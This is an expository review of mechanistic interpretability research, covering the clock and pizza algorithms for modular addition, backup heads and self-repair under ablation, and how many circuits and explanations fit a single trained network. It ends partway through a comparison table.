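Doubling is necessary because the midpoints of all pairs with the same sum lie on one line through the centre, but not all on the same side of the centre. The midpoint of 1 and 1, which also add up to 2, is at 30°, opposite 210°. Doubling either angle gives the same direction, 60°. The region around each line forms a pair of opposite slices, hence the name.

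A network can approximately double the angle t using absolute values, because |cos t| − |sin t| is close to cos 2t. ReLUs compute absolute values easily, since |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). For our midpoint, the first coordinate is 0.43 − 0.25 = 0.18. The same calculation on axes turned by 45° gives 0.35 as the second. The point (0.18, 0.35) is at about 63°, close enough to the exact 60° that 2 still gets the highest score, at 0.40, compared with 0.35 for 3 and 0.34 for 1.

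### Telling them apart

With exact doubling, the pizza's score would be

|cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c)).

The second factor is the clock's score. The first depends on how far apart the two inputs are, so the pizza gives the right answer a lower score for some sums than for others. That score is 1 for 1 + 1, 0.5 for 5 + 9, and 0 for 4 + 10, although all three sums equal 2. The clock always gives the right answer a score of 1. The pizza's score for 4 + 10 is 0 because 4 and 10 are on opposite sides of the circle, so their midpoint is the centre. The midpoint of 1 and 7, which add up to 8, is also the centre, so the midpoint can't distinguish the two sums.

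Trained networks avoid this problem by using several circles with different values of k. Numbers that are opposite on one circle are usually not opposite on another, so the circles correct each other's errors. Zhong and colleagues used p = 59, for which no two numbers are exactly opposite, but nearly opposite numbers cause the same problem.

"The Clock and the Pizza" compares a standard one-layer transformer with one whose attention was constant, so that it could not multiply inputs. With only one circle of its embeddings kept, the constant-attention network's accuracy fell to 32.8%, and it failed at particular values of a − b, the difference between the inputs, as expected of the pizza algorithm. With three circles, it reached 91.4% and the standard transformer reached 100%. In the one-circle versions of the constant-attention network, the pizza formula explained about 99% of the variance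 in the scores, and the clock formula about 75%.

Zhong and colleagues also devised two measures that classify a network automatically. *Gradient symmetricity* measures how similarly the score responds to small changes in the representations of a and b. A pizza uses only the sum of the two representations, so changing either has the same effect. In a clock, the effect of changing one depends on the other. Gradient symmetricity was 0.99 for the constant-attention network and 0.33 for the standard one. *Distance irrelevance* measures how little the score of the right answer depends on a − b. It was 0.17 for the constant-attention network and 0.85 for the standard one.

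Zhong and colleagues applied these measures to networks that kept different amounts of the attention pattern, from none to all of it. Networks with little attention learned the pizza algorithm and networks with a lot learned the clock algorithm, with a fairly sharp transition between the two. In wider networks the transition came at a higher level of attention. Zhong and colleagues think this is because width strengthens the linear layers more than it strengthens attention. Some networks near the transition may use the clock algorithm on some circles and the pizza algorithm on others.

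The two methods do not cover all the trained networks. Of the one-layer transformers that reached perfect validation accuracy, only 34% had embeddings circular enough to meet Zhong and colleagues' strict criterion. For networks with two to four layers, the figure was between 6% and 12%. The other networks arranged the numbers along lines or more complicated curves, and Zhong and colleagues left the algorithms these networks use for later work.

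When p is 59, there are only 3,481 possible inputs, so one can check them all. A clock and a pizza that are both perfectly accurate give the same answer on every possible input. Their scores differ, however, so strictly speaking they compute different functions. The scores therefore provide some evidence about the mechanism before anyone examines the network's internals.

### The dispute over group multiplication

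Modular addition is an example of a group, a set with a rule for combining any two elements into a third. Permutations, the ways of rearranging a fixed number of objects, form another group, where combining two permutations means carrying out one after the other.

McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, describe a disagreement over how networks learn group operations. In 2023, Chughtai and colleagues proposed that networks generalise the clock algorithm to all groups by representing each element as a matrix and multiplying the matrices to combine elements. Stander and colleagues later examined networks trained on permutations under the same conditions and found circuits based on cosets instead.

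A coset is a set of elements that are equivalent in some respect. The permutations of three cards that put card 1 in the middle form a coset, as do those that put card 2 last. Only one permutation belongs to both. A network can therefore identify the result of two shuffles by finding enough cosets that contain it, without multiplying matrices.

Unlike the contrast between clock and pizza, which came from different networks, this disagreement is between two teams that studied networks trained in the same way. McCracken and colleagues regard the coset finding as refuting the general method. But a wave and a coset can sometimes describe the same unit. Suppose a unit's activation follows cos(2π × 11a/66) in addition modulo 66. The fraction simplifies to a/6, so the activation is the same for 1, 7, 13 and every other number that leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 6. One researcher could correctly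 report that the unit computes a wave, and another could correctly report that it detects a coset.

### One algorithm or several

McCracken and colleagues use this connection to argue that clocks, pizzas and multi-layer perceptrons all carry out the same abstract algorithm. The idea comes from the Chinese remainder theorem, which lets us identify a number from its remainders. For example, 9 + 5 modulo 12 leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 3, so it is 2, 5, 8 or 11. It also leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 4, so it is 2, 6 or 10, and the only number in both lists is 2.

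A prime number such as 59 has no factors except 1 and itself, so McCracken and colleagues introduce approximate cosets, which are sets of numbers to which a unit responds similarly instead of identically. One circle in Zhong and colleagues' pizza network had k = 17. Since 17 × 7 = 119, which is two full turns of 59 plus 1, adding 7 to a number moves it only 1/59 of the way round this circle. A unit that responds most strongly to the answer 0 will therefore respond almost as strongly to 7, 14, 45 and 52. On another circle, with k = 3, the nearest neighbours of 0 are 19, 20, 39 and 40, so only 0 itself belongs to both groups.

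Real units respond to a wider range of numbers than this, so two frequencies (values of k) are usually not enough. McCracken and colleagues prove that, if the frequencies are random, the right answer beats every other by more than a fraction δ of its own score, with probability at least ρ, when the number of frequencies m satisfies

m > (2 ln n − 2 ln(2 − 2ρ)) / (ln(π/δ) − 1),

where n is the number at which the addition wraps round. For n = 59, a margin of one tenth and a probability of 90%, five frequencies are enough. For n = 5,900 the number rises only to nine. In their experiments, the number of frequencies that clocks, pizzas and perceptrons learned did grow roughly with the logarithm of n. There is one known exception. Perceptrons with a single hidden layer and no trainable embedding learn all of the roughly n/2 frequencies.

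There is good evidence that these networks share a structure. McCracken and colleagues trained perceptrons and transformers with one to four layers, for both prime and composite n, and found that units from all of them looked alike once they had rearranged the numbers to bring every wave to the same frequency. But the shared algorithm is loose. It requires units that follow waves of several frequencies and respond to approximate cosets containing the answer, and their theorem shows that units which each follow a single wave behave this way automatically. The algorithm does not specify how a network builds such units, and this is where clocks and pizzas differ. McCracken and colleagues accept this, comparing the situation to a standard search algorithm that programmers can implement with different data structures.

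*On the geometry and topology of representations* (2025) hypothesizes that different architectures perform modular addition by approximating the same geometric map, and differ only in the intermediate representations they pass through. Placing each of the two input numbers on a circle gives two angles, u and v, which together specify a point on a torus, the surface of a ring. The map takes that point to the angle u + v on a single circle.

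A network that starts from circles and adds correctly can hardly avoid computing some version of this map, because the map is the task in geometric form. The more informative part of the hypothesis concerns the intermediate steps, where the clock and pizza still differ. On a single circle, the pizza doesn't even compute the map exactly, because the length of its result depends on u − v.

Philosophers have discussed a similar problem under the name multiple realisation, the idea that different mechanisms can carry out the same function. *Computational complexity as a potential limitation on brain–behaviour mapping* (Ozkirli, Herzog and Jastrzębowska, 2025) relates this idea to degeneracy in the brain and compares it to different operating systems running the same word processor. Whether two such computers are doing the same thing depends on whether we compare the document or the machine instructions.

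Clocks and pizzas are likewise the same algorithm at one level of description and different algorithms at another, and neither level is correct for all purposes. The shared description is enough to estimate how many frequencies a network will need for a larger n, but not to predict what will happen if someone prunes the network to one circle, because a pizza, unlike a clock, will then fail on numbers that are nearly opposite each other.

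## How backup components hide a circuit from ablation

The clock and the pizza usually occur in different networks, but a single network can also compute the same output in more than one way. If one component makes up for the loss of another, ablation hardly changes the output, so an important component looks unimportant.

### One component at a time

Suppose a language model has to choose between two answers. Its margin is the score, or logit, it gives the right answer minus the score it gives the wrong one. A primary attention head adds 3 to the margin. A backup head adds nothing while the primary is working, but adds 2.5 if the primary is removed. Nothing else affects the margin.

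Ablating the primary lowers the margin from 3 to 2.5. Ablating the backup has no effect, because it was already inactive, but ablating both lowers the margin to 0. A researcher who tests one head at a time would conclude that the primary matters a little and the backup not at all, and the two measured effects add up to only a sixth of the joint effect.

The order of removal matters too. Removing the backup has an effect of 2.5 if the primary is already gone, and removing the primary has the full effect of 3 if the backup is already gone. Averaging each head's effect over both orders gives 1.75 for the primary and 1.25 for the backup. These averages add up to 3, but the backup never contributes 1.25 in any run of the network.

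### Pre-emption and overdetermination

Philosophers of causation know this problem from cases such as two people throwing stones at a bottle. If both stones hit at once and either alone would have broken the bottle, its breaking is overdetermined. If the first stone breaks it, and the second person would have thrown only if the first had missed, the first throw pre-empts the second. The natural way to test whether a throw caused the breaking is to ask whether the bottle would have survived without that throw, but this test gives the wrong answer in both cases.

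The primary and the silent backup are a case of pre-emption. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) suggest analysing such cases with Joseph Halpern's theory of actual causality, which, roughly, lets us hold some facts fixed while we ask what would have happened. If we hold fixed that the second person did not throw, the bottle would have survived without the first stone. Similarly, if we hold the backup at its silent output and remove the primary, the margin falls by the full 3. This is the primary's direct effect, whereas the 0.5 from ordinary ablation is its total effect.

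Holding the other stone fixed does not help with overdetermination, because that stone breaks the bottle anyway. Only removing both makes a difference.

### Backup heads in GPT-2 small

In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) found backup heads while studying how GPT-2 small finishes sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The right answer is Mary, the name that appears only once, and the model gives it a higher probability than John in 99.3% of such sentences. The circuit they describe has 26 heads. Some detect the repeated name, others steer attention away from it, and three name-mover heads copy the remaining name to the output.

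Wang and colleagues ablated a head by replacing its output with its average output over sentences that had the same grammar but three unrelated names. When they ablated the name movers, other heads that do not normally copy the name began to do so. They called these heads backup name movers. They also found two negative name movers, which make the right answer less likely even in the intact model.

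Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, measured how much backup components hide from ablation. Ablating all three name movers lowered the margin only from 2.57 to 2.29. The eight known backups were already contributing a little before the ablation, and their direct contribution rose from 0.57 to 1.68 after it. Ablating the name movers and the backups together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their individual effects.

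### AND, OR and additive combinations

Backups are one of several ways components can combine. In *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) describe three: an AND gate, where the receiving component needs all of its inputs; an OR gate, where any one input is enough; and an ADDER gate, where each input contributes its own share.

Two kinds of patching experiment can tell these gates apart. *Noising* is ordinary activation patching, which puts an activation from a corrupted input into the normal run. *Denoising* restores a normal activation in the corrupted run. In the table, components A and B together add 3 to the margin, and each entry is the size of the change a researcher would see.

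| Combination | Remove A | Remove B | Remove both | Restore A | Restore B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AND | 3 | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| OR | 0 | 0 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| ADDER (A gives 2, B gives 1) | 2 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Primary A, silent backup B | 0.5 | 0 | 3 | 3 | 0 |

Noising one component at a time reveals AND gates but misses OR gates, and denoising does the opposite. Chen and colleagues therefore ran both, labeling a connection AND if only noising found it, OR if only denoising did, and ADDER if both did. They tested these labels on the Mary and John task in GPT-2 small by deleting one or two connections to the same component. Deleting one OR connection had little effect, while deleting one AND connection did about as much damage as deleting two. The OR gates almost always joined heads that Wang and colleagues had assigned the same function.

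Most methods for finding circuits rely on noising. They also favour small circuits, and a small circuit can reproduce the behaviour with just one connection from each OR gate. Which connection survives may depend on the order of the search or on random starting values. Chen and colleagues ran one such method, EdgePruning, with 30 random seeds. Circuits of 1,000 connections differed from each other by about 90 more connections when the method used noising alone than when it used both tests. (In an extreme case of non-uniqueness, *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) reports two circuits that both complete the task perfectly but overlap by only 4.1%.)

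The combined method's labels depend on the two searches returning circuits of similar size, and its circuits reproduce the model's behaviour no better than those from noising alone. As the last row of the table shows, denoising misses silent backups just as noising does, because it restores a component by copying its output from the normal run, where a silent backup has none. The method can find overdetermination, where parts do the same work at the same time, but not a part that starts working only when another fails.

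### What self-repair consists of

Wang and colleagues suspected that backup heads came from dropout, which switches off random activations during training and so might encourage spare capacity. McGrath and colleagues found the same behaviour in Chinchilla 7B, a language model trained without dropout, which ruled dropout out as a general explanation. They gave the model 1,209 factual prompts and replaced the output of one attention layer at a time with that layer's output on other prompts. They measured how much each later layer contributed directly to the model's top-ranked token.

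Some later attention layers contributed more after the ablation, which McGrath and colleagues named the Hydra effect. Late MLPs often lower the preferred token's logit in the intact model, and they did so less when an attention layer had stopped promoting that token. In the middle layers, the two changes together restored about 70% of the lost logit. By layer 23 of 32, almost all of the compensation came from the MLPs.

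Ablating single heads on ordinary text gives a less tidy picture. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, did this in several model families and defined self-repair as

self-repair = change in the right token's logit − change in the head's direct effect.

If a head contributes 0.5 directly and ablating it lowers the logit by only 0.2, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. Our primary head has a self-repair of 2.5. Rushing and Nanda found self-repair in many heads in later layers, but it was incomplete on average. It also varied greatly from token to token, and on some tokens the model did better without the head.

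Part of this repair comes from LayerNorm, a step that divides the residual stream by a measure of its size before the transformer computes its logits. Removing a head usually makes the stream smaller, so dividing by its size leaves the remaining contributions slightly larger. Suppose a head supplies 0.5 of a token's logit of 10, and removing it increases the remaining contributions by 2%. The remaining 9.5 becomes 9.69, so the logit falls by 0.31 instead of 0.5, even though no other head or neuron has changed its output. Rushing and Nanda estimate that LayerNorm makes up for around 30% of a head's direct effect, though they regard this number as a rough indication, not a precise measurement.

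Another part of self-repair comes from components that suppress what the head promotes. If a head adds 1 to a logit and a later neuron responds by subtracting 0.7, ablating the head removes both effects, so the logit falls by only 0.3. Rushing and Nanda found that a few neurons often did much of this repair, but not always the same ones. For one head in a small model, no neuron was among the ten most active in repair on more than 16% of the tokens they examined. In GPT-2 small, *Copy Suppression* (2023) attributes 39% of the self-repair on the Mary and John task to the two negative name movers, which suppress the correct name less once the name movers are ablated.

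The remainder includes backups in the ordinary sense, components that begin to promote the answer. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) measures the backup response separately from the release of suppression in GPT-2 XL, a larger version of GPT-2 small. When ten important heads were ablated, the backup response accounted for 0.51 of the 0.97 logits of repair. When twenty or more were ablated, it contributed at least twice as much as the release of suppression. However, the backup response is measured as the net change across all components other than the ablated and suppressing heads, so it may include more than dedicated backups.

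### All subsets of twelve neurons

Researchers often ablate or patch a whole group of components at once and report that the model's answer changed. In *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, Yavuz (2026) asks how much of such a group is necessary. A group of 12 neurons has only 4,096 subsets, so a researcher can test them all. The work is a small, single-author preprint on models with 0.6 to 1.7 billion parameters.

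The main experiment uses questions with an intermediate step, such as "Who killed the father of the main character of The Lion King?" The intermediate answer is Simba and the final answer is Scar. For each question, Yavuz chose 12 neurons and set them to the activations they have when the question only asks who the main character is. This made the model prefer the intermediate answer in 10 of 11 questions for Qwen3-1.7B, 10 of 11 for Llama-3.2-1B and 8 of 10 for Gemma-3-1B. Patching 12 random neurons never had this effect.

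Changing the answer rarely required the full group. On the Lion King question, 4 neurons were enough in Qwen, 8 in Llama and 7 in Gemma. For 3 of the 10 questions where the full group changed Qwen's answer, two subsets with no neurons in common could each change it too. The same was true for 7 of 10 questions in Llama and 7 of 8 in Gemma. Yavuz identified these pairs of subsets from the margin and did not check them by generating text.

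These alternatives need not be backups. The neurons' effects mostly added up, and addition with a threshold can produce the same pattern. Suppose four neurons each lower the margin by 1 when patched. If the margin is 1.5, any two of them change the answer, so the group contains two separate pairs that each suffice. If the margin is 3.5, all four are necessary. The neurons do exactly the same thing in both cases. Consistent with this, separate subsets existed in 13 of 15 cases where the model's margin was below 4, but in only 4 of 13 where it was higher. (Yavuz chose the cut-off after seeing some of the results.)

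Another of Yavuz's experiments shows that a group of neurons can pass the usual controls and still have nothing to do with the content of the question. Qwen3-0.6B had to choose a country's capital from two options. Setting 12 selected neurons to zero lowered the margin by 27%, while zeroing random neurons made almost no difference. The effect was almost perfectly additive and held for rephrasings and new questions. These results could easily be mistaken for evidence that the neurons help retrieve capitals.

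Yavuz then replaced the neurons' activations with those from other capital questions, and the margin hardly changed. The activations were nearly the same on every question, so they could not have carried information specific to Paris. Setting them to zero had removed a constant that the rest of the network relied on. Resampling from comparable inputs can detect this problem, which a control with random neurons would miss.

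Resampling does not solve the problem of backups, though. McGrath and colleagues and Rushing and Nanda both used it, and their models still compensated.

### Searching for what takes over

The direct remedy for backups is to ablate components together, but the number of combinations grows quickly. GPT-2 small's 144 heads form 10,296 pairs and 487,344 triples, and testing every subset would take about 2 × 10⁴³ runs. Testing only pairs would not be enough in this model, because name-moving involves three primary heads and eight backups.

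Gong and colleagues avoid most of this computation by starting from a known primary set. They ablate each other head twice, once with the primary set intact and once with it removed, and rank the heads by how much their effect grows. In our example, the backup's effect grows from 0 to 2.5, while that of an irrelevant head stays at 0. The number of ablations grows only in proportion to the number of heads. Gong and colleagues also prove that measuring with the primary set removed can be necessary. In the intact model, a perfectly silent backup and an irrelevant head can have the same activation, gradient and ablation effect, so no score based on these can distinguish them.

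For the three name movers, the method ranked a known backup above another head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best method that used only the intact model. Removing other sets of three heads whose removal did similar damage did not reveal the backups. Gong and colleagues then removed the name movers while holding the eight top-ranked heads at their normal outputs, so that those eight heads could not respond. The margin fell by a further 0.90, which is good evidence that these heads do much of the repair.

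Completeness tests can reveal a missing backup. Wang and colleagues call a circuit complete if it responds to the removal of its parts as the full network does. In our example, removing the primary lowers the full network's performance by 0.5, but it lowers the performance of a circuit that contains only the primary by 3. The gap of 2.5 shows that the circuit is missing something, and adding the backup closes the gap.

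For the name movers, Gong and colleagues measured a gap of 0.47, which fell to 0.24 when they added their eight top-ranked heads. Adding random heads instead gave a gap of 0.50. A cruder method, which selected heads only for having large effects once the name movers were removed, reduced the gap further, to 0.18. But the effect of ablating those heads on the model's outputs was much less like that of ablating the known backups. A small gap can therefore show that a circuit responds by the right amount, but not that it contains the right heads.

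The method also works less well outside this task. Across 12 tests of four kinds of head, its scores agreed with measured repair in 11, but the average correlation was only 0.12. It finds backups only for the primary set that the researcher supplies. Once those backups are ablated too, further heads may start to respond, so a complete search would have to continue until none did. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their circuit, even with backups included, fails the hardest completeness tests.

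### Part of the mechanism, or a product of the intervention

It is unclear why training would produce backups, since an intact model never has a head deleted while it is running. McGrath and colleagues conjecture that training itself occasionally breaks components, which would favor robustness. Rushing and Nanda are more inclined to see much of self-repair as a by-product. Ablation can put a network into a state that no input would produce, and training does not optimize its behavior there. LayerNorm's rescaling is the clearest example of a by-product, since it would happen whatever the ablated head had been doing.

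Backup heads are harder to dismiss as a by-product, because Rushing and Nanda observed them copying names on ordinary text with nothing ablated. The backups also began to copy names in the original task when given the residual stream that the name movers normally read. This suggests that both groups respond to the same signal, and that the name movers' output normally cancels it before it reaches the backups. Rushing and Nanda connect this with the idea that the residual stream holds a draft answer and each layer corrects its remaining errors. They also note evidence against applying this idea everywhere, such as the fact that previous-token and induction heads do not seem to have backups.

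Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that nothing switches on at all. They had four language models judge statements as true or false, and found one or two neurons in each model that carried about half of the effect. Instead of deleting these neurons, they varied their signal by a dose λ. At λ = 1 the neuron has its normal activation, at 0 it does not distinguish true from false, and at −1 it has the activation for the opposite answer. The contribution of a later component then followed a straight line,

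contribution = own + γλ,

where "own" and γ are constants for that component. Take own = 1 and γ = −1. The component contributes 0 in the intact model and looks silent. It contributes 0.5 when half the signal is gone and 1 when all of it is. A backup that switched on only after a failure would stay at 0 until the signal fell below some level.

Of 81 later components, 68 responded reliably to the dose, and 52 of those opposed the signal. Lines fitted to three doses explained 65–91% of the variance in responses at doses in between. In GPT-2 small's name task, seven of the ten heads that the method could reach showed the same linear relationship, and all seven opposed the name movers. On this view, ablation reveals a relationship that was already active in the intact model. However, the main experiments cover only one task and components chosen for their connection with words for truth and falsity,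 and other smooth curves might also fit.

It can also be misleading to describe setting a neuron's activation to zero as "removing" the neuron. Suppose the activation is 5 for true statements and 3 for false ones, so the neutral value is 4. Setting it to zero on a true statement corresponds to a dose of λ = −4, which signals "false" by putting the activation four times as far below neutral as a false statement would. Some of the compensation that follows may be a response to that exaggerated signal rather than to the loss of the neuron.

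Even a linear response would hide the neuron's importance from ablation, and such a response can matter outside experiments. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* describes compensation after 4-bit quantisation, which stores weights at low precision to save memory. When ten heads of Pythia-410M were quantised, their direct contribution fell by 1.70 logits but the output fell by only 0.54, so the rest of the network made up for most of the loss even though no head was deleted. The researchers chose poor quantisation settings on purpose, so normal use would probably cause less damage. An explanation of why the model answered "Mary" on one occasion can leave out a head that contributed nothing, but a prediction of what the model will do after someone compresses it or deletes its name movers has to include that head.

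## How many circuits and algorithms fit one trained network

Wang and colleagues' circuit of 26 attention heads is one explanation of how GPT-2 small predicts "Mary", and a different search might have found another. Finding out how many explanations would pass the usual tests requires checking every candidate. A language model has far too many candidates for this, but checking them all is feasible in a network with a handful of neurons.

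### Two strategies and their tests

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained networks to compute logic gates and searched them exhaustively. They sort mechanistic interpretability methods into two strategies. In *where-then-what*, the researcher finds a circuit that reproduces the network's behaviour and then works out what its parts compute. In *what-then-where*, the researcher starts with a candidate algorithm and looks for neurons that carry it out.

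Their main example is XOR, which takes two inputs, A and B, and outputs 1 if exactly one of them is 1. There are several ways to build it from simpler gates, including these two:

- (A OR B) AND NOT (A AND B)
- (A AND NOT B) OR (B AND NOT A)

For the circuit-first strategy, the usual criterion is

circuit error = 1 − share of inputs on which the circuit and the full network agree.

Méloux and colleagues ran each circuit without the rest of the network and called it perfect if its error was zero. They then interpreted the circuit by assigning each neuron a logic gate and a cut-off above which its activation counts as 1 rather than 0. An interpretation is consistent if each neuron's value always matches the output of its gate, given the values of the neurons that feed it.

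The algorithm-first strategy relies on interchange interventions. Suppose the algorithm is the first recipe above and the network is processing (0, 0). On another input, (1, 0), the OR gate has the value 1. Inserting that 1 into the run on (0, 0) changes the algorithm's output from 0 to 1. The network's output should change in the same way when the researcher gives the neurons assigned to the OR gate the activations they have on (1, 0). Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is the share of all input pairs (16 in this case) for which the algorithm and the network agree after such a swap. A perfect assignment has an IIA of 1 for every gate.

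This test is demanding because the two recipes predict different results. When the network processes (1, 1), inserting the OR gate's value from (1, 0) does not change the output, since OR is 1 on both inputs. Inserting the value of "A AND NOT B" from (1, 0) changes the output from 0 to 1. But each prediction applies to the neurons the researcher assigned to that gate, so one network can satisfy both recipes under different assignments.

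### Every explanation of a tiny network

The XOR network had two hidden layers of three neurons each. Of all its possible circuits, 85 were perfect, and these had an average of 535.8 consistent interpretations each, or 45,543 in total. For the algorithm-first strategy, Méloux and colleagues tried only the two recipes above and found perfect assignments for both, 159 in total.

In a second XOR network, a single neuron can be interpreted as different logic gates. In one of the network's circuits, a first-layer neuron has its lowest activation when both inputs are 1, a middling one when a single input is 1, and its highest when both are 0. With a cut-off of −0.003, the neuron outputs 1 unless both inputs are 1, which makes it a NAND gate. With a cut-off of 0.321, it outputs 1 only when both inputs are 0, which makes it a NOR gate. A neighbouring neuron can take the other role. With similar choices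 in later layers, this circuit has 24 interpretations, and the network's 59 perfect circuits have 114,230 in total.

These totals overstate how many substantially different explanations there are. Of 56 formulas for XOR, four had perfect assignments in the second network. One was the first recipe. Another was

NOT ((A AND B) OR NOT (A OR B)),

which is the same recipe rewritten by a standard rule of logic, and it used the same neurons with 0 and 1 swapped. The remaining two added an unnecessary step. The first network is the better evidence, because the two recipes tested there compute different intermediate values. Even so, a rule that counted rewordings as one explanation would shrink the totals a great deal.

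The counts are too low in other respects. The search assigned gates only to single neurons, and a search that allowed more flexible matching between gates and activations would find more interpretations.

### Width, workload and sparsity

Méloux and colleagues repeated the search on networks of different widths. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of perfect assignments rose from 8 to 3,700. They left out networks with no valid explanation and, for the larger searches, skipped the densest circuits. Fewer than 2% of networks had exactly one perfect assignment, and none had exactly one circuit interpretation.

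Training networks to compute more gates had the opposite effect. Méloux and colleagues fixed the width at three and trained networks to compute between one and six gates at once. The number of explanations per gate fell significantly as the number of gates rose to four, then levelled off. The number of candidate circuits per gate did not change, so the fall suggests that a network computing more gates has less spare capacity for alternatives.

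Other changes to training helped less. Adding noise to the inputs cut the average number of perfect circuits from 52 to 29, but raised the number of interpretations per circuit from about 2,300 to 16,400. Untrained networks that happened to compute a gate also had several explanations, so training does not create the problem.

Choosing the sparsest circuit did not single out one explanation in these experiments. The circuit with 24 interpretations was among the 12 sparsest in its network. The sparsest circuit is also not necessarily the right one, and it is likely to leave out any backups. Méloux and colleagues question whether we should reject an entirely different explanation because it needs one more node. *Characterizing Mechanistic Uniqueness and Identifiability Through Circuit Analysis*, a follow-up on small logic networks, reports only a weak correlation between uniqueness and training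 methods that induce sparsity.

Méloux and colleagues also trained a larger network to tell handwritten zeros from ones. Its last layers, which were about as small as the XOR network, contained 3,209 valid circuits. Any valid circuit in the earlier layers could continue into each of these, so the full network has either no valid circuit or at least 3,209. A small part of a larger network can therefore also have many valid circuits, though we cannot infer from this experiment how common that is in transformers.

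### Seventy-five circuits for copying

Nobody can enumerate all the circuits of a language model, but researchers can run a circuit search many times and compare the results. Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) did this in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* with five Pythia models of 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. In the task, an extended version of ABCAB, the model saw five random words, a target word, ten distractors and the first five words again, and had to produce the target.

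Makou and colleagues varied only how common the words were, using four frequency bands and a control mixture, with three independent samples of each. They ran ACDC on every sample in each of five models, which gave 75 circuits. ACDC is an algorithm that starts from the whole network and removes each connection whose ablation changes the output by less than a threshold.

They measured the overlap of two circuits as the number of shared connections divided by the number that occur in either. Two circuits of 100 connections that share 50 overlap by 50/150, or 33%. Circuits from different bands overlapped by 76.3% on average in the smallest model and 36.6% in the largest. Circuits from different samples of the same band overlapped by only slightly more, 79.5% and 38.5%, so most of the mismatch between circuits appeared even when the band stayed the same. The low overlap between bands in the largest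 model therefore does not show that it handles rare and common words with different machinery.

Makou and colleagues then tested whether the differing connections have different functions. They started from the connections that occurred in all five conditions, added those found only in one band, and measured accuracy on every band. Specialised connections should have mainly improved accuracy on their own band, but accuracy on the other bands rose 81–97% as much.

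The connections common to all five conditions could not match the full circuit's accuracy by themselves, and in the largest model they reached only 14% of it. Adding the connections found in at least three conditions closed at least 99% of the gap in every model above 70 million parameters. This shared core contains most of the previous-token and induction heads that perform the copying.

In another test, Makou and colleagues intervened on the full models instead of the circuits, replacing the residual stream at the final position with the one from a prompt in another band. In the four larger models, the output followed the other prompt's target at least 94% of the time, almost exactly as often as when both prompts came from the same band. The models seem to represent the answer in the same way whether the word is rare or common.

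A negative result like this would mean little if the method could not detect different mechanisms, so Makou and colleagues trained small transformers to follow one of two rules, depending on a cue at the start of the prompt. Under one cue the model had to copy from the prompt, and under the other it had to recall a memorised pairing. Ablations confirmed that the two rules relied on different components in six of the trained models. In these six, circuits for the two rules overlapped by only 21%, and the connections specific to one rule did not help with the other.

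But the copying circuits were not perfectly interchangeable. In the largest model, circuits from the two rarer bands were 92% accurate on common words, while circuits from the two more common bands were 72% accurate on rare words. Makou and colleagues attribute this difference to the rare-word circuits having more connections. A smaller study of subject–verb agreement in the same five models also found broad transfer and a sufficient shared core, but not this asymmetry.

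*Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) compared circuits for variants of a task that differed in, for example, syntax. A circuit found on one variant was faithful to another in fewer than half of the pairs, so some differences between circuits may reflect real differences in mechanism. High overlap between circuits can also mislead. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) found that circuits made of whole components overlap even between unrelated tasks, whereas circuits made of neurons are specific to their task.

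### Seven choices an analyst has to make

Makou and colleagues kept the search method fixed and changed the inputs, whereas Mahale (2026), in the single-author preprint *Explanation Multiplicity*, varied the tool's settings. The European Union's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to document their systems' general logic. Mahale asked whether two competent analysts would file the same description if they used the same tool with different, equally defensible settings.

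Mahale searched for circuits in GPT-2 small on the task with Mary and John, varying seven choices: the objective of the search, the type of ablation, the source of the corrupted activations, the evaluation metric, the threshold that sets circuit size, the wording of the prompts and the random seed. Every option came from a published implementation, and he registered the plan in advance. Of the 15,840 combinations that would run, 7,561 returned a circuit. For the rest, no circuit met the threshold.

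A fixed rule then described each circuit by which layers dominate (early, middle or late) and how widely the computation is spread. The descriptions differed in 73.2% of pairs, compared with about 89% if the nine that occurred had been equally common. The most common description, a widely distributed computation in the early layers, applied to 41% of circuits. The next, a sparse computation in the late layers, applied to 28%.

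Fixing the evaluation metric, the most influential of the seven choices, reduced the disagreement to 59.4%. Circuit size mattered more. When Mahale compared only circuits of equal size and dropped size from the statement, 27.1% of pairs still disagreed about which layers dominate, compared with 38.2% for random circuits of the same sizes. The discovered circuits contain information about location, but not enough to ensure that two analysts will agree.

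The median pair of circuits overlapped by only 4%, but this is not strong evidence that they have nothing in common, because much of the low overlap follows from their sizes, which ranged from 10 to 10,000 connections. A circuit of 10 connections that lies entirely inside one of 10,000 overlaps with it by 0.1%. According to Mahale's size counts, in about 47% of all pairs one circuit was at least 25 times as large as the other, so their overlap could not have exceeded 4% whichever connections they contained. A quarter of all pairs overlapped by at least 21%, which is possible only when the sizes differ by less than a factor of five. A third of pairs were that close in size, and about three quarters of those overlapped by at least 21%.

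### Whether the differing circuits do the same thing

Mahale considers Makou and colleagues' result the strongest objection to his own. If searches find different members of a family of equivalent circuits, disagreement about the connections may not matter. So he checked whether his circuits got the same examples right.

Any two circuits agreed on 60% of examples on average, in the sense that both were right or both were wrong. Some agreement arises by chance. If two circuits are each right 72% of the time and their errors are unrelated, they will both be right on 52% of examples and both wrong on 8%, which also makes 60%. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

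kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

The measure of agreement is 1 when agreement is perfect and 0 when it is no better than chance. Mahale's circuits scored 0.015, and he concludes that they are not functionally interchangeable.

| | Makou and colleagues | Mahale |
|---|---|---|
| Models | Five Pythia models | GPT-2 small |
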